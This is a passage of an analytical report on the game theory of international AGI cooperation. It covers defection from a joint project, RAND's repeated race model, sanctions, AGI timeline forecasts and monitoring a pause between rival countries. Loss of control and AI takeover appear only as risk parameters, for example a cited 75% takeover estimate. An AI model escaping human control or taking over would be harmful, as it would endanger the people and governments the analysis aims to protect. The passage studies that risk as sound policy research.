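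Even a long lead in AI gives a decisive advantage only if it can be turned into power over countries with nuclear weapons. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state before that state noticed and acted. Governments can keep command systems off every outside network, and a surprise attack that blocked most launches could still leave dozens of warheads. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe ways AI might still weaken nuclear deterrence. It might locate submarines and mobile missiles, and fast autonomous weapons might destroy command posts before anyone could respond. They also cite Ding and Dafoe's more sceptical view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, which software cannot manufacture.

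A defector's former partners would be unlikely to use nuclear weapons over a broken agreement, so it does not need to be able to win a nuclear war. If its AI lead let it make its own chips and keep its economy going, it could defeat an embargo even if its partners' warheads were still intact. A defector may therefore find it easier to turn a lead into safety than sceptics about world domination suppose. But its partners could also make many milder threats, such as closing ports and freezing assets, that a lead in software does little to block.

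The last step is for the defector to keep control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government has no decisive advantage if it loses control of the AI meant to provide it, and that very fast acceleration makes this more likely. Anthropic, which would benefit from faster self-improvement, also says that full self-improvement might raise the risk of losing control. Acceleration that lengthens a defector's lead can therefore also lower the chance that the defector is the one who uses it.

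Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put their conclusion into a payoff table for two countries. Advocates of racing give a country a payoff of 4 if it races alone and 3 if both hold back. Given the doubts about decisive advantage, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 4 to 3, so racing is no longer better than holding back when the rival holds back. They say only the order of the numbers matters. In the terms of a joint project, they have lowered the probability of success, p, rather than the value of winning, V.

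### What uncertainty does to the odds

Uncertainty about all these steps does not simply lower p. Imagine that the defector's final lead over its partners, measured in months, follows a normal distribution, and that a lead is decisive if it is longer than 12 months. If the expected lead is μ and the standard deviation is σ, then

p = 1 − Φ((12 − μ)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The table shows p for a long shot, which expects to finish six months ahead, and for a favourite, which expects to finish 18 months ahead. It also gives the smallest penalty that would deter each one under the illustrative payoffs.

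| Standard deviation of the lead | Long shot: p | Penalty needed | Favourite: p | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.02 | 0 | 0.98 | over 1,700 |
| 6 months | 0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | about 200 |
| 12 months | 0.31 | about 8 | 0.69 | about 80 |

Greater uncertainty makes defection more attractive to a partner that would probably fail, because it needs luck to win and a wider spread of outcomes improves its chances. A partner that already expects to win has less reason to defect as uncertainty grows, since surprises can only hurt it. Without any threat from the other partners, the one likely to fail would leave once the standard deviation was above about seven months.

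The long shot's p never reaches 0.5 and the favourite's never falls below it, however wide the spread. A penalty of 30 puts the break-even odds at 0.5, so with these payoffs it deters every member that expects a lead of less than 12 months, no matter how uncertain the returns to AI capability are. The favourite is much harder to deter. A penalty of 50 would be enough if its p were under 0.6, but that would require a standard deviation of about 24 months.

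Partners could do more by raising the lead a defector needs for decisive advantage. If they kept their own programme strong enough to raise it from 12 months to 18, the favourite's p would fall to 0.5 at every level of uncertainty, and the long shot's would fall from 0.31 to 0.16 in the most uncertain case.

A bell curve may be the wrong shape for the distribution of leads. The lead might be about 30 months if self-sustaining acceleration happens and about three if it does not, with little in between. p is then roughly the chance of acceleration, and small errors in the other estimates hardly affect it. A government that put that chance at 25% would expect an average lead of nearly ten months, but would have only about a one in four chance of success.

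Misjudging the spread can do as much harm as misjudging the average. If an overconfident favourite assumes a standard deviation of 3 months when the correct figure is 12, it believes that p is 0.98 when it is actually 0.69, and the penalty needed to deter it rises from about 80 to over 1,700.

### Racing or pausing with an uncertain prize

In the race-or-pause game that Roussel and colleagues model, uncertainty works against racing. The chance that the front-runner of the two states wins depends on its capability lead Δ and on technological uncertainty σ:

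chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

The smallest lead guarantees victory when σ is close to zero, but the contest is nearly a coin toss when σ is large. Pausing means a safety level of 1, and racing means a level s of 0.85, which creates the 15% risk of losing control. In return, a state that races against one that pauses performs as if it had 0.15 more capability. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Each state loses K if control is lost.

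If the other state pauses, pausing is the better choice when

K ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × L − 1,

where L is the state's chance of losing if both pause. This is the cooperation threshold. Take two equal states (L = 0.5) and a winner that takes everything (W = 1). With σ = 0.1, K has to be about 1.6, so losing control must be 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. With σ = 0.2 it has to be only about 0.8. At σ = 0.1, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but at σ = 0.2 it raises it only to 68%, which is less reason to accept the risk. Lowering W to 0.7 while σ stays at 0.1 has almost the same effect as doubling σ.

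A second threshold tells a state when to pause even though its rival is racing. For equal states this is much higher, about 8.9 with σ = 0.1 and 2.2 with σ = 0.2. The two thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds:

- **Preemption.** Both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. With equal states and σ = 0.1, this happens when K is below 1.6.
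- **Trust.** Both would rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone. This covers values of K between 1.6 and 8.9.
- **Safe Harmony.** Both pause whatever the other does, as they would if K were above 8.9.
- **Subversion.** The front-runner pauses and the laggard races. It arises only when one state is ahead. If the front-runner's lead is 0.2 and K is 2, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the front-runner pauses.

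Subversion is the closest the model comes to defection by a weak member. Greater uncertainty favours restraint here too. When σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the laggard's chance of winning goes up whether it races or pauses, but the gain from racing rather than pausing falls from 26 percentage points to 17. The value of K at which it would pause falls from about 3.6 to 1.6.

This seems to contradict the example of the uncertain lead, where a wider spread gave a state with poor odds more reason to defect. The two cases differ in what a state gets by holding back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the contest continues during a pause, so a laggard that pauses can still win by luck. A loyal member of a joint project has given up its private chance of winning for a fixed share, C, so it can benefit from luck only if it leaves. If a project let its members keep some chance of coming out ahead, uncertainty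 would give them less reason to leave.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that states move once, that each knows how far ahead or behind it is, and that the race ends with the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues suspect that states unsure of their relative position would be more willing to pause, a possibility other researchers had already studied.

### What rivals know about each other

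*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that choose how much safety to give up for speed in a race to build a dangerous technology. Its contest function is the same as the one above, with 1/σ replaced by m, called decisiveness. A small advantage in performance nearly decides the race when m is high, while the weaker state often wins by luck when m is low. The paper compares cases where neither state knows any capabilities, even its own, where each knows only its own, and where capabilities are public.

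A more decisive race is usually more dangerous. If a little extra speed hardly changes who wins, a state gives up little safety to get it, but the temptation grows with m. Hidden capabilities are never riskier than private ones, because a state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind has little idea whether giving up safety will help.

Public knowledge leads states that learn they are far apart to compete less, and states that learn they are close to cut corners to get in front. In the limiting case where the better performer always wins, and where a rival's victory is nearly as bad as a disaster (a payoff of 0.1 against 0), a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses half of the maximum safety, while a leader that is only 0.09 ahead chooses a tenth. In simulations with this level of hostility, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above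 6. The two values of σ above, 0.2 and 0.1, correspond to m = 5 and m = 10, which fall on either side of this threshold.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with four cases, one for each combination of close or distant rivals and secret or public capabilities. In the 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about long-range missiles without showing them. The Americans believed they were far behind and built as fast as they could, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. The Soviets publicly demonstrated their capability with Sputnik when the two countries were nearly equal, and the space race followed. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have mostly not tried to catch up. With only one case per combination, these are illustrations more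 than a test, and other explanations fit some of them. South Africa's neighbours, for example, had little capacity to race.

The findings raise a difficulty with inspection in a joint AGI project. Members that share research and inspect each other's data centres know each other's capabilities, and sharing makes them more equal than they would otherwise be. In the model, this combination produces the most corner-cutting on safety when the technology is decisive. Openness would discourage a weak member from leaving if it could see how far behind it was, but it could tempt a member that saw it was almost level with the strongest. This is an extension of the argument rather than a result, because the model covers safety, not departure, and includes no agreements or penalties.

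Decisiveness can also change during a project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists kept publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could predict fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They spent 0.4% of national income on the Manhattan Project in 1944, and they went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Members of a joint AGI project could likewise be content to share while nobody knows what works, then become more tempted to leave once the remaining steps are clear. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that thinks the race is still a lottery might cut corners just because it believes its rival thinks otherwise.

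## How uncertain timelines change the payoff of defecting

The formula for the break-even odds treats a defector as learning the result on the day it leaves. A real bid for decisive advantage would take months or years, and the defector's former partners could act against it throughout, so the harm they could do would depend on how long the contest lasted. A member deciding whether to defect therefore has to consider when AGI is likely to arrive as well as who is likely to get there first.

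### Why punishment needs a future

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who meet only once have no reason to cooperate. If the players meet repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other defects, and the loss of future cooperation can outweigh the one-time gain from defecting.

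The threat of punishment fails to deter defection if both players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both defect in it. Neither then has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. By the folk theorem, cooperation can survive if the game has no known end and the players care enough about the future.

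AGI might end the game, but nobody knows when, and a defector could still face retaliation in the months or years before that happens. Some people who favour racing nevertheless conclude that cooperation is hopeless. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, quotes one who argues that a country cannot build its own AGI in retaliation once a rival has won. This is a good reason to doubt only those threats that would be carried out after the game ends.

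### RAND's race in rounds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out how much future play is needed to sustain cooperation in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries play a repeated game. In each round, each country chooses either a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. AGI may arrive in any round. Exactly one country develops it first, and the game then ends.

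Abraham and colleagues write p for the chance that a round ends without AGI. This report uses q for that chance instead, because p already stands for the chance that a defection succeeds. Their C and F also differ from the C and F used so far, which are a defector's payoffs from staying and from failing. The values in the table are invented for illustration.

| RAND's letter | Meaning | Illustrative value |
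|---|---|---|
| A | Payoff to the country that develops AGI first | 10 |
| B | Payoff to the other country | 2 |
| c | Cost to both countries if either has chosen to accelerate when AGI arrives | 1 |
| x | Chance that a country at the baseline pace gets AGI first against one that accelerates | 0.3 |
| C | Each country's return from a round without AGI in which both keep to the baseline | 1 |
| D | Each country's return from a round without AGI in which both accelerate | 0.5 |
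| F | Return from a round without AGI to a country that accelerates alone | 1.2 |

The cost c covers dangers such as losing control of the AI, misuse by people building weapons, and conflict between great powers. The returns C, D and F are the profits and other benefits of ordinary AI progress along the way.

If AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. If both keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. A country that accelerates alone wins 70% of the time and expects 6.6 after paying the cost, while its rival expects 3.4. If both accelerate, each expects 5, which is 1 less than if both had kept to the baseline.

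The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With the illustrative numbers, the first quantity is 1.6 and c is 1. If c were above 1.6, a country that expected its rival to hold back would want to hold back too, and the countries would only need to trust each other. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

Adding more rounds does not help by itself. If the countries fix their pace at the start and never respond to each other, accelerating alone pays better both when AGI arrives (6.6 against 6) and when it doesn't (1.2 against 1). Cooperation becomes possible once the countries can react. In the version that Abraham and colleagues analyse, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and after that both accelerate until AGI arrives. Neither country gains by breaking the arrangement if

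c + [q/(1 − q)](C − D) > (1 − q)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + q(F − D).

The left-hand side is what a country loses by accelerating. It is sure to lose c, because both countries suffer that loss if even one of them is accelerating when AGI arrives. It also loses C − D in each round without AGI, counting the current one, and it can expect q/(1 − q) such rounds. The right-hand side is what the country gains. Its better chance of winning only counts if AGI arrives in the round in which it accelerates, since its rival matches its pace afterwards. If AGI doesn't arrive then, it earns F for that round rather than D.

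With q = 0.4, the left-hand side is 1.33 and the right-hand side is 1.24, so cooperation holds. With q = 0.3, they are 1.21 and 1.33, so cooperation fails. The two sides are equal at about q = 0.36. If a round lasts a year, each country will cooperate as long as it thinks the chance of AGI in the coming year is below about 64%.

This result depends heavily on the stakes. Raising the winner's payoff from 10 to 20 moves the threshold to about 0.62, so cooperation would fail once the annual chance of AGI passed 38%. Raising c from 1 to 1.5 lowers the threshold to about 0.07. If c is above 1.6, cooperation holds even if AGI is certain to arrive this year. Timelines matter most to countries that think AGI is very valuable and only moderately dangerous.

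The interim returns matter much less. If C, D and F were all zero, the threshold would be 0.375, almost the same as before. The threat works mainly by taking away the defector's head start, so a joint project would deter defection better if it could speed up quickly after a member left.

A round should therefore last as long as partners need to notice a defection and respond. For a country that sees a 60% chance of AGI within a year, a head start is worth 0.96 if its partners take a year to respond, because there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives before they react. If they respond after three months, that chance is about 20% and the head start is worth 0.33. If they need two years, the head start is worth 1.34, which is more than the cost c.

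### What the RAND model leaves out

Abraham and colleagues assume the same chance of AGI in every round but acknowledge that it may change as knowledge accumulates. A rising chance can undermine cooperation well before AGI is close. If both countries know that q will fall below 0.36 on a particular date a few years from now and stay there, they will expect cooperation to collapse then, and backward induction applies from that point just as it does from a known last round. Not knowing the date helps sustain cooperation, because a country cannot be sure that the current round is the last in which restraint is in its interest.

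The danger may also grow. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds accumulating existential and systemic risks and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. In the earlier model's notation, c might rise while q falls, and the outcome would depend on which changed faster.

In the model, acceleration affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives, which is hard to believe. If holding back also delayed AGI, the countries would collect the return C for more rounds, which would strengthen the case for cooperation unless they were impatient for AGI itself.

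A more serious problem for a joint project is that both countries in the model share one estimate of q. The model doesn't cover a case where one member puts q at 0.3 and would accelerate while its partner puts q at 0.5 and would not.

### Sanctions that start before the outcome is known

In RAND's game, partners can punish a defector only by racing. Partners in a joint project could also stop selling chips to a defector and close their markets to it as soon as they learned it had left. The penalty S falls only on a defector that fails, but these sanctions would also hurt one that eventually succeeds, until the outcome is decided.

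Suppose a defector succeeds at a rate of λ a year and fails at a rate of μ a year, so its chance of success on any given day is about λ/365. Sanctions reduce its payoff by s a year until it succeeds or fails. It discounts the future at a rate δ, so a payoff a year away is worth slightly less to it than the same payoff today. V, F and S have their original meanings.

Let W be the value of defecting. Over a very short time dt, the defector gains V with probability λdt, gets F − S with probability μdt, and pays s·dt in sanctions. Otherwise the contest goes on and it still has W, slightly discounted:

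W = λV·dt + μ(F − S)·dt − s·dt + [1 − (λ + μ + δ)dt]W.

Solving for W gives

W = (λV + μ(F − S) − s) / (λ + μ + δ).

The sanctions therefore reduce the defector's payoff by a total of s/(λ + μ + δ). If the contest continues to its end, the chance of success is still λ/(λ + μ), which is 0.5 when λ = μ. The table uses illustrative payoffs of V = 100 and F = 50, with no penalty for failure, sanctions of 10 a year and a discount rate of 0.05.

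| Rate of success and of failure, each | Average length of the contest | Value of leaving, no sanctions | Total cost of sanctions | Value of leaving, with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 6 months | 73 | 5 | 68 |
| 0.3 a year | 20 months | 69 | 15 | 54 |
| 0.1 a year | 5 years | 60 | 40 | 20 |

When staying in the project is worth 60, the same sanctions deter a member that expects the contest to last 20 months but not one that expects it to last six, even though both think they have an even chance of winning.

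Part of the difference comes from discounting, since a prize five years away is worth less today. The comparison slightly overstates the case for staying, because the project's own benefits might also take longer to arrive, which would lower C. The cost of the sanctions would be the same either way.

A member stays if the annual sanction s is at least λ(V − C) − μ(C − F) − μS − δC. With no penalty for failure (S = 0), the minimum is 27 a year when λ and μ are both 1, and 6 a year when both are 0.3. A faster contest needs harsher sanctions because they have less time to add up.

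Sanctions are most useful against a confident defector. Suppose a member has a 90% chance of success and expects to know the result in about a year (λ = 0.9 and μ = 0.1). A penalty imposed only on failure would have to be 320 to deter it, much more than anyone could take from it. Sanctions of 32 a year would deter it without any penalty, because it is certain to face the sanctions but has only a 10% chance of facing the penalty.

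Partners lose much of this advantage if they are slow. If sanctions begin six months after the defection, perhaps because the members spent that time arguing about them, they lower the defector's payoff by about 2, 11 and 35 in the three cases instead of 5, 15 and 40. In the fastest case, the contest is often over before sanctions start. A secret defection would cause the same delay, and the defector's hidden chips might let it make progress in the meantime.

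Sanctions may also lower the defector's odds of success, which can matter more than the losses they impose directly. Suppose that an embargo on chips cuts the success rate from 0.3 to 0.15 a year. Leaving under sanctions is then worth 40, down from 54. A defector that could give up and take its 50 without further punishment would do so immediately, but it would still have done better to stay in the project.

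### How far the forecasts disagree

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026. The main reason was a METR report that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the change, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to what most people mean by AGI, will arrive before 2028.

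Less than three months before the new forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, gave a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Even his version of their model put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. The new forecast's methods give median dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they published in a hurry and may have made modelling errors.

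Others who take the METR findings seriously are more cautious. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured only how AI speeds up AI research. Building AI that beats experts in every field may also require data from those fields, which faster AI research doesn't supply. He also thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration.

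The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress, using a measure similar to METR's. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, so outsiders could not check it. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI inside OpenAI and Google handles much shorter tasks than the best-known forecasts assume, and that the gap is growing.

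The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives far later dates. In June 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the expert's median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute's definition is strict (for example, running the AI must cost no more than five times as much as human labour), but that alone can't explain a gap of more than twenty years.

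The panel answered before METR published its report, and forecasters of this kind have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, though by less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. This record is a good reason to distrust a date of 2050 but a weaker reason to trust 2027, because a forecaster can be right about the next benchmark and wrong about when AI will replace most workers.

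These forecasts imply very different values of q. On the estimates of Lifland and colleagues, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2027 is between 0.35 and 0.65. The institute's median expert gives AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039 (a quarter of 80%), or less than 2% a year, so q for one year is about 0.98. With the illustrative numbers in RAND's game, where the threshold was 0.36, a player would want to accelerate only on the shortest AI Futures timeline, and then only barely. If the winner's payoff were 20 and the threshold 0.62, a player would want to accelerate on most of the AI Futures forecasts. On the institute's median forecast, a player would hold back in both cases.

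### What members with short and long timelines would conclude

If a member expects the contest to be over in about six months, sanctions of 10 a year would reduce its payoff by only 5. Leaving is worth 68 to it and staying 60. To keep it in the project, its partners would have to add a penalty of at least 17 for failure. It also has a reason to leave soon, because another member with the same forecast might leave first, which would lower the value of staying.

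Yet some of the people with the shortest timelines are among the strongest supporters of an agreement. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international deal, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher safe and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. In RAND's notation, they think c is large, and a large enough c makes restraint worthwhile however soon AGI arrives. The likelihood of theft also makes a lead less valuable. So short timelines push a government towards defection only if it thinks it can control what it builds and keep it secret. A government with short timelines that is confident of both would be the hardest to keep in the project.

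A member that expects a contest of about five years reaches the opposite conclusion about the same threat. Even without sanctions, leaving is worth no more to it than staying, and with them it is worth much less. It is more likely to doubt that its partners would keep the sanctions up, since governments change and embargoes leak. If it expected the sanctions to lapse after two years, they would reduce its payoff by about 16 instead of 40. It may also see no need to decide now, because it can collect the benefits of membership and reconsider if AGI starts to look closer.

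Partners with long timelines could easily set sanctions too low to deter a member with short ones. If they think success and failure each come at a rate of 0.3 a year, sanctions of 6 a year would seem enough to them, but deterring a member that puts both rates at 1 would take sanctions of 27 a year. That member would leave, and the partners would think it had acted against its own interest.

Forecasts can also change faster than treaties. Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. Suppose a government had revised its forecast in the same way and expected its contest to end when such a researcher arrived. If the median went from four years away to eight months away, the government's total loss from sanctions of 10 a year would have fallen from about 45 to about 9, even though nobody had weakened the sanctions. Its chance of winning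 might not have changed.

Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than AGI arriving in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback in case AGI takes longer. Sanctions that pass his test would have to start within weeks at close to full strength, because a member with short timelines gives little weight to anything after the first few months. They would also have to last for years, because a member with long timelines may be counting on its partners to lose interest. Partners could agree in advance on the fast start and the long duration, and set the level of sanctions for the member with the shortest timelines, even if the others think those timelines are wrong.

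## A solved example: a secret advance that may be caught in time

Partners can also lower a defector's chance of success by catching it early. Gan works out how much detection is enough for two rival countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. The countries are not building AGI together, but they face much the same temptation. Either could keep training in secret, and its bid would fail if the other found out soon enough to respond.

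### Four payoffs

The two countries are a leader and a follower six months behind it. Each chooses whether to pause its AI programme or advance. Gan assigns a value of 1 to a country's survival and a further 4 to strategic control, which the two share equally unless one takes it all. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would leave both countries with only these deductions. Its probability is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does, and 40% if both do.

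| What happens to a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without inspection, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both countries therefore advance, and each gets 1.0. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, so the example is more useful for how its parts fit together than for the dates it produces.

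### How much risk of being caught is enough

Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring under an agreement would produce if one country were cheating. Findings arrive at random, so the chance that a secret advance goes unnoticed for w months is e^(−mw). Each country pays 27m for the monitoring, whether or not it cheats.

Here w is the response window. If a finding arrives within it, the other country restarts its own programme and the two are back in a contested race, worth 1.0 to each. If no finding arrives in time, the cheat gets 3.2. On average, cheating pays

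e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0,

which is no more than the 2.5 from complying as long as e^(−mw) is at most 1.5/2.2, or 0.68. A 32% chance of being caught is therefore enough to deter.

This is the break-even formula with no penalty. The success payoff V is 3.2, the failure payoff F is 1.0, staying is worth C = 2.5, and S is zero, so

p* = (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.68.

The defector's chance of success, p, is the chance that it goes unnoticed for long enough. A country that gets caught loses 1.5 because the agreement ends and the race begins, not because anyone fines it. At the threshold, a 32% chance of losing 1.5 offsets a 68% chance of gaining 0.7.

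The follower's window at the start of the pause is 12 months, so the countries need 0.383/12, or about 0.032, findings a month (0.383 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.68). That is an average wait of 31 months for a finding. Monitoring at this rate still deters a breakout, even though it would usually detect one long after it had succeeded.

### Deterring a breakout is easier than stopping one

A government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce that chance to 10%, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, six times as many. That would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, while cooperating instead of racing raises it by only 1.5.

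Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, so the most they will buy is enough to produce 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, a breakout at the start of the pause still has a 51% chance of success. In this example, no level of monitoring that both would accept makes an attempt likely to fail.

The agreement therefore depends on each country having roughly the payoffs that the other thinks it has. Suppose the follower values control at 6 instead of 4. Its break-even odds fall to 0.56, so deterring it takes a 44% chance of being caught. If the leader had planned for a 32% chance, the follower would go ahead and probably not be caught.

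### Why the window shrinks

The 12-month window is based on estimates for the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the raw American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan calibrates the follower in his model to these estimates. Copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. As the gap narrows there is less to copy, and the follower has to rely on its own much slower research, so a six-month lead takes 12 months to close.

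During a pause that both countries respect, neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. In the model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so a secret programme that begins a year later starts out doing its own research twice as fast. It therefore covers the same distance in less time.

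| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Chance a breakout goes unnoticed, with the most monitoring both would buy | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for just enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.51 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.57 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.67 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The chance in the third column passes the break-even odds of 0.68 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. Enough monitoring could still deter a breakout at month 24, but paying for it would leave each country with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it can get by racing.

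The leader is as far ahead at month 24 as it was on the first day, so nothing visible changes in the meantime. A treaty that required inspectors to find cheating within ten months would be strict enough at the start but not a year later.

Cooperation also ends sooner if the leader responds slowly. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9. Cooperation would also end at month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months. How fast AI improves in a full-speed race has little effect. When Gan doubles the length of that race from 18 to 36 months, the end of cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

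Tom Davidson raised the same worry about Plan A, the proposed American–Chinese slowdown, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, with much more alarming numbers. Plan A holds back software while computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the plan designers' estimate that ten times the computing power makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. One that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation would then be too late.

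Most of the disagreement is about how much extra computing power speeds up research. Gan's model uses a square root, so ten times the computing power makes research 3.2 times as fast. A list of open research questions about *Plan A* gives a best guess that ten times less computing power would slow the takeoff sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The two figures don't measure exactly the same thing, but if they are roughly comparable, the window shrinks faster than in the table.

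Both analyses imply that limiting chips would help. The window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a pause that also froze the stock of chips would stop it shrinking. Davidson leans towards starting with chips frozen and letting AI improve slowly through software. The drawbacks he sees are that software leaks to secret programmes more easily than chips do, and that gains from software may produce systems whose reasoning people cannot read.

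### Rivals that are more alike

Members of a joint AGI project would probably be closer in capability than Gan's leader and follower, since they would share models. His variations with more similar rivals may therefore fit such a project better than his main example does.

A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader does its own research at full speed and doesn't depend on copying, so it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than either country would pay for, so no agreement can start. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could start but would last only about five months.

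If the two countries are equal in capability too, a secret advance puts the cheat ahead immediately. What matters then is how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. Suppose it has to equal the progress that a country racing at full speed makes in 12 months. The window at month d of the pause is then

12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months,

which is 12 at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the countries cannot cooperate at all, and if it takes an 18-month lead, they can cooperate until month 22.8.

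A joint project has one advantage over a pause, which is that a defector would have to outpace a programme that is still doing research. A country that breaks a pause competes with a rival that has stopped.

Cooperation also ends sooner when bargaining strength is unequal. If the leader would win 55% of control in a contested race instead of half, cooperation lasts only until month 10.8, and at 60% only until month 2.9. This happens because the model gives the follower the same smaller share under the agreement as in a race. Staying is then worth only 2.32 to the follower, and its break-even odds fall to 0.62, even though its worse prospects in a race give it more to fear from being caught. If the agreement still guaranteed it 2.5 while its payoff from a race fell to 0.88, its break-even odds would rise to 0.70. A project's founders could therefore avoid this problem by giving weaker members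 a larger share of the benefits than they would win in a race.

### Would the other country really race again?

The deterrent works only if a country that discovers cheating would rather restart than go on waiting. With the illustrative payoffs it would, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting 0.6. Gan also gives the general condition. Write r₁ and r₂ for the risk of catastrophe when one country advances and when both do, Y for the value of survival, Z for the value of control, h for the country's share of control in a race, and k for the extra cost of developing AI instead of pausing. Restarting is better when

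(1 − r₂) × hZ > k + (r₂ − r₁) × Y.

The left-hand side is the control that the country regains, allowing for the chance that nobody survives. The right-hand side is the money it spends to regain that control, plus the extra risk to everything else it values. With the illustrative numbers, the left-hand side is 1.2 and the right-hand side is 0.8. If the risk in a two-country race were above about 53% instead of 40%, and nothing else changed, waiting would be better for the country.

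Some people who want a pause think the risk is higher than that. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses a 75% chance that AI takes over if development runs at full speed. Under that assumption, Gan's simulation of the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time if they race from the start of the pause, and 2.3% of the time if both respect a 36-month pause. The leader would then rather wait than respond to a breakout, so the follower has nothing to fear from being caught, and no amount of monitoring deters it.

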